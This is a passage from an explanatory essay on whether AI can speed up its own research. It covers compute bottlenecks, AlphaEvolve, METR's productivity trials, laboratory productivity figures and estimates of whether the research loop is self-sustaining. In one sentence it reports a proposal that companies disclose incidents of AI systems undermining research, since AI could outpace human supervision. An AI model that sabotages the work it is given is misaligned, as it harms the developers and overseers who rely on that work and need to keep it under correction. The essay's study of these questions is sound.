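- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers and engineers as good as the best in the world, 200,000 chips and 50 years.

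Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, because it would have almost no time to think about its results. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that, by the same reasoning, AutomatedCorp should achieve far more. An AI company whose researchers think 50 times as fast as people would be in AutomatedCorp's position.

The inference from slow to fast is less secure than it looks. In the table above, a thousandfold loss of thinking does most damage when σ is low, which is also when a thousandfold gain helps least. Being sure that SlowCorp would achieve almost nothing may therefore be a reason to doubt that AutomatedCorp would gain much. Greenblatt and Lifland can reply that it would be an odd coincidence if today's companies were right at the point where more thinking stops helping. But companies choose how to divide their money between staff and chips. If the two are complements,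 companies will try to keep them in balance, and so will usually be close to the point where more of only one helps little.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are among those who think a shortage of computing power will be a serious constraint. In 2025, they doubted that an explosion based on software alone could improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden expect it to go several factors of ten further. Part of the disagreement is about whether better algorithms relieve the shortage. Forethought observes that in the past, better algorithms have reduced the computing power that each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that these improvements also let developers train more powerful models. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, the same chips can run no more useful experiments than before.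 Improvements made after a model's main training are easier to test on a small scale, so the shortage should affect them less.

Some algorithms may also be useful only on larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality. With computing power of 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds a larger machine. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. But developers have been building ever larger systems, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that suit hardware of a fixed size. Automated researchers that couldn't get more chips would have a strong reason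 to look for them.

### What AI has contributed so far

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a small working example of AI that speeds up its own development. Gemini, the company's main language model, proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

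These savings are real but small compared with the normal pace of AI progress. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, developers save 1% about every three days.

For everyday programming, the best-known evidence is a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

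METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, rather than risk having to work without AI. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. The first trial is a good reason to treat such estimates with caution.

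The laboratories report larger effects. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were adding roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But AI may write more lines than a job needs, and a researcher who gets code eight times faster still has to wait for the experiment to run.

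In another comparison, closer to research itself, Anthropic tested its models against human researchers at deciding what an AI research project should do next. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans about half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This matters because a better mind could save the most computing power by choosing experiments well.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It probably wouldn't have shifted that computing power unless its researchers found the models useful. But OpenAI didn't say how large the share was to begin with, and the figure doesn't measure how much more research got done.

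Results on standard tests are mixed as well. Recent models usually beat people at improving a program's performance, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most of the time at complicated debugging. Alan Chan and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that such tests may not reflect how much research AI is doing inside companies. They would like companies to publish other figures, including how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff. They also want companies to report incidents in which AI systems undermine the work, since AI could speed research up faster than people can supervise it.

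Cunningham and colleagues also cite two studies of how well AI comes up with research ideas and carries them out. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2025 that AI-written ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with ideas from people. In 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts to have AI do research autonomously and found weaknesses in both its judgment of ideas and its execution. These weaknesses are a problem for fully automating research, because a project that pursues poor ideas wastes much of the effort that automation adds.

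### Whether the loop keeps itself going

Cunningham and colleagues combine figures like these into a rough test of whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

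Their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research inputs also roughly tripled, so a given proportional increase in effort brings about the same proportional increase in efficiency.
2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must roughly double the amount of research that gets done, which works out at about 15% more research for each point.

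Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have raised research productivity roughly tenfold. Even if productivity rose fourfold, as Anthropic's staff say, and AI contributed nothing at the start, the gain is only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet.

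That conclusion could easily change. One cited estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else stayed the same, this would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, and Anthropic's fourfold gain would be enough. But if staff are only twice as productive, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain is about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

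The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect that each additional point helps more than the last, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Passing the threshold might speed up AI progress only briefly. If AI can speed up only one of two processes that each take half of a model's training time, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to a factor of two. AI currently helps most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Some of that work also has limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

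### More minds or better ones

Faster AI research might not produce any form of superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help with improving algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might become superb at programming, mathematics and optimising AI while improving slowly at work where good data are scarce and success is hard to judge. Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence require a system to be far better than humans at many general kinds of thinking, so such an AI might not qualify. A narrow system might still discover something that made its successors broadly capable, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

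The estimates of *r* also blur the distinction between Bostrom's forms. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI. If a new model is cleverer instead, they ask how many extra copies of the old one would have sped up research by the same amount. They chose to count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5.

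This makes the calculation possible, but it assumes that enough ordinary minds can always replace a better one. Bostrom suspects that some problems can't be solved by any number of ordinary minds. If designing a new kind of mind is one of those problems, the number of ordinary minds could grow rapidly, with a high *r*, and still never solve it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids this assumption by tracking how better technology both lets AI do more research with the same computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so a large surplus of AI work on some can't make up for a shortage on others. A developer could then have millions of AI researchers and still depend on a few people for the judgements that AI can't make. Cheaper copies of the same AI would hardly help that developer, but a somewhat more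 capable model could help a great deal.

Developers can use the same improvement to run more AIs, run them faster, or make each one more capable. Greenblatt has estimated what a millionfold increase in effective compute would make possible, and Davidson and Houlden use his figures to imagine the result of six years' progress. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would end up with 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would also surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical one. The increases in number and speed follow from fairly ordinary assumptions about efficiency. The gain in quality is extrapolated from differences between people, and measurements of today's systems can't confirm that the extrapolation holds so far beyond the human range.
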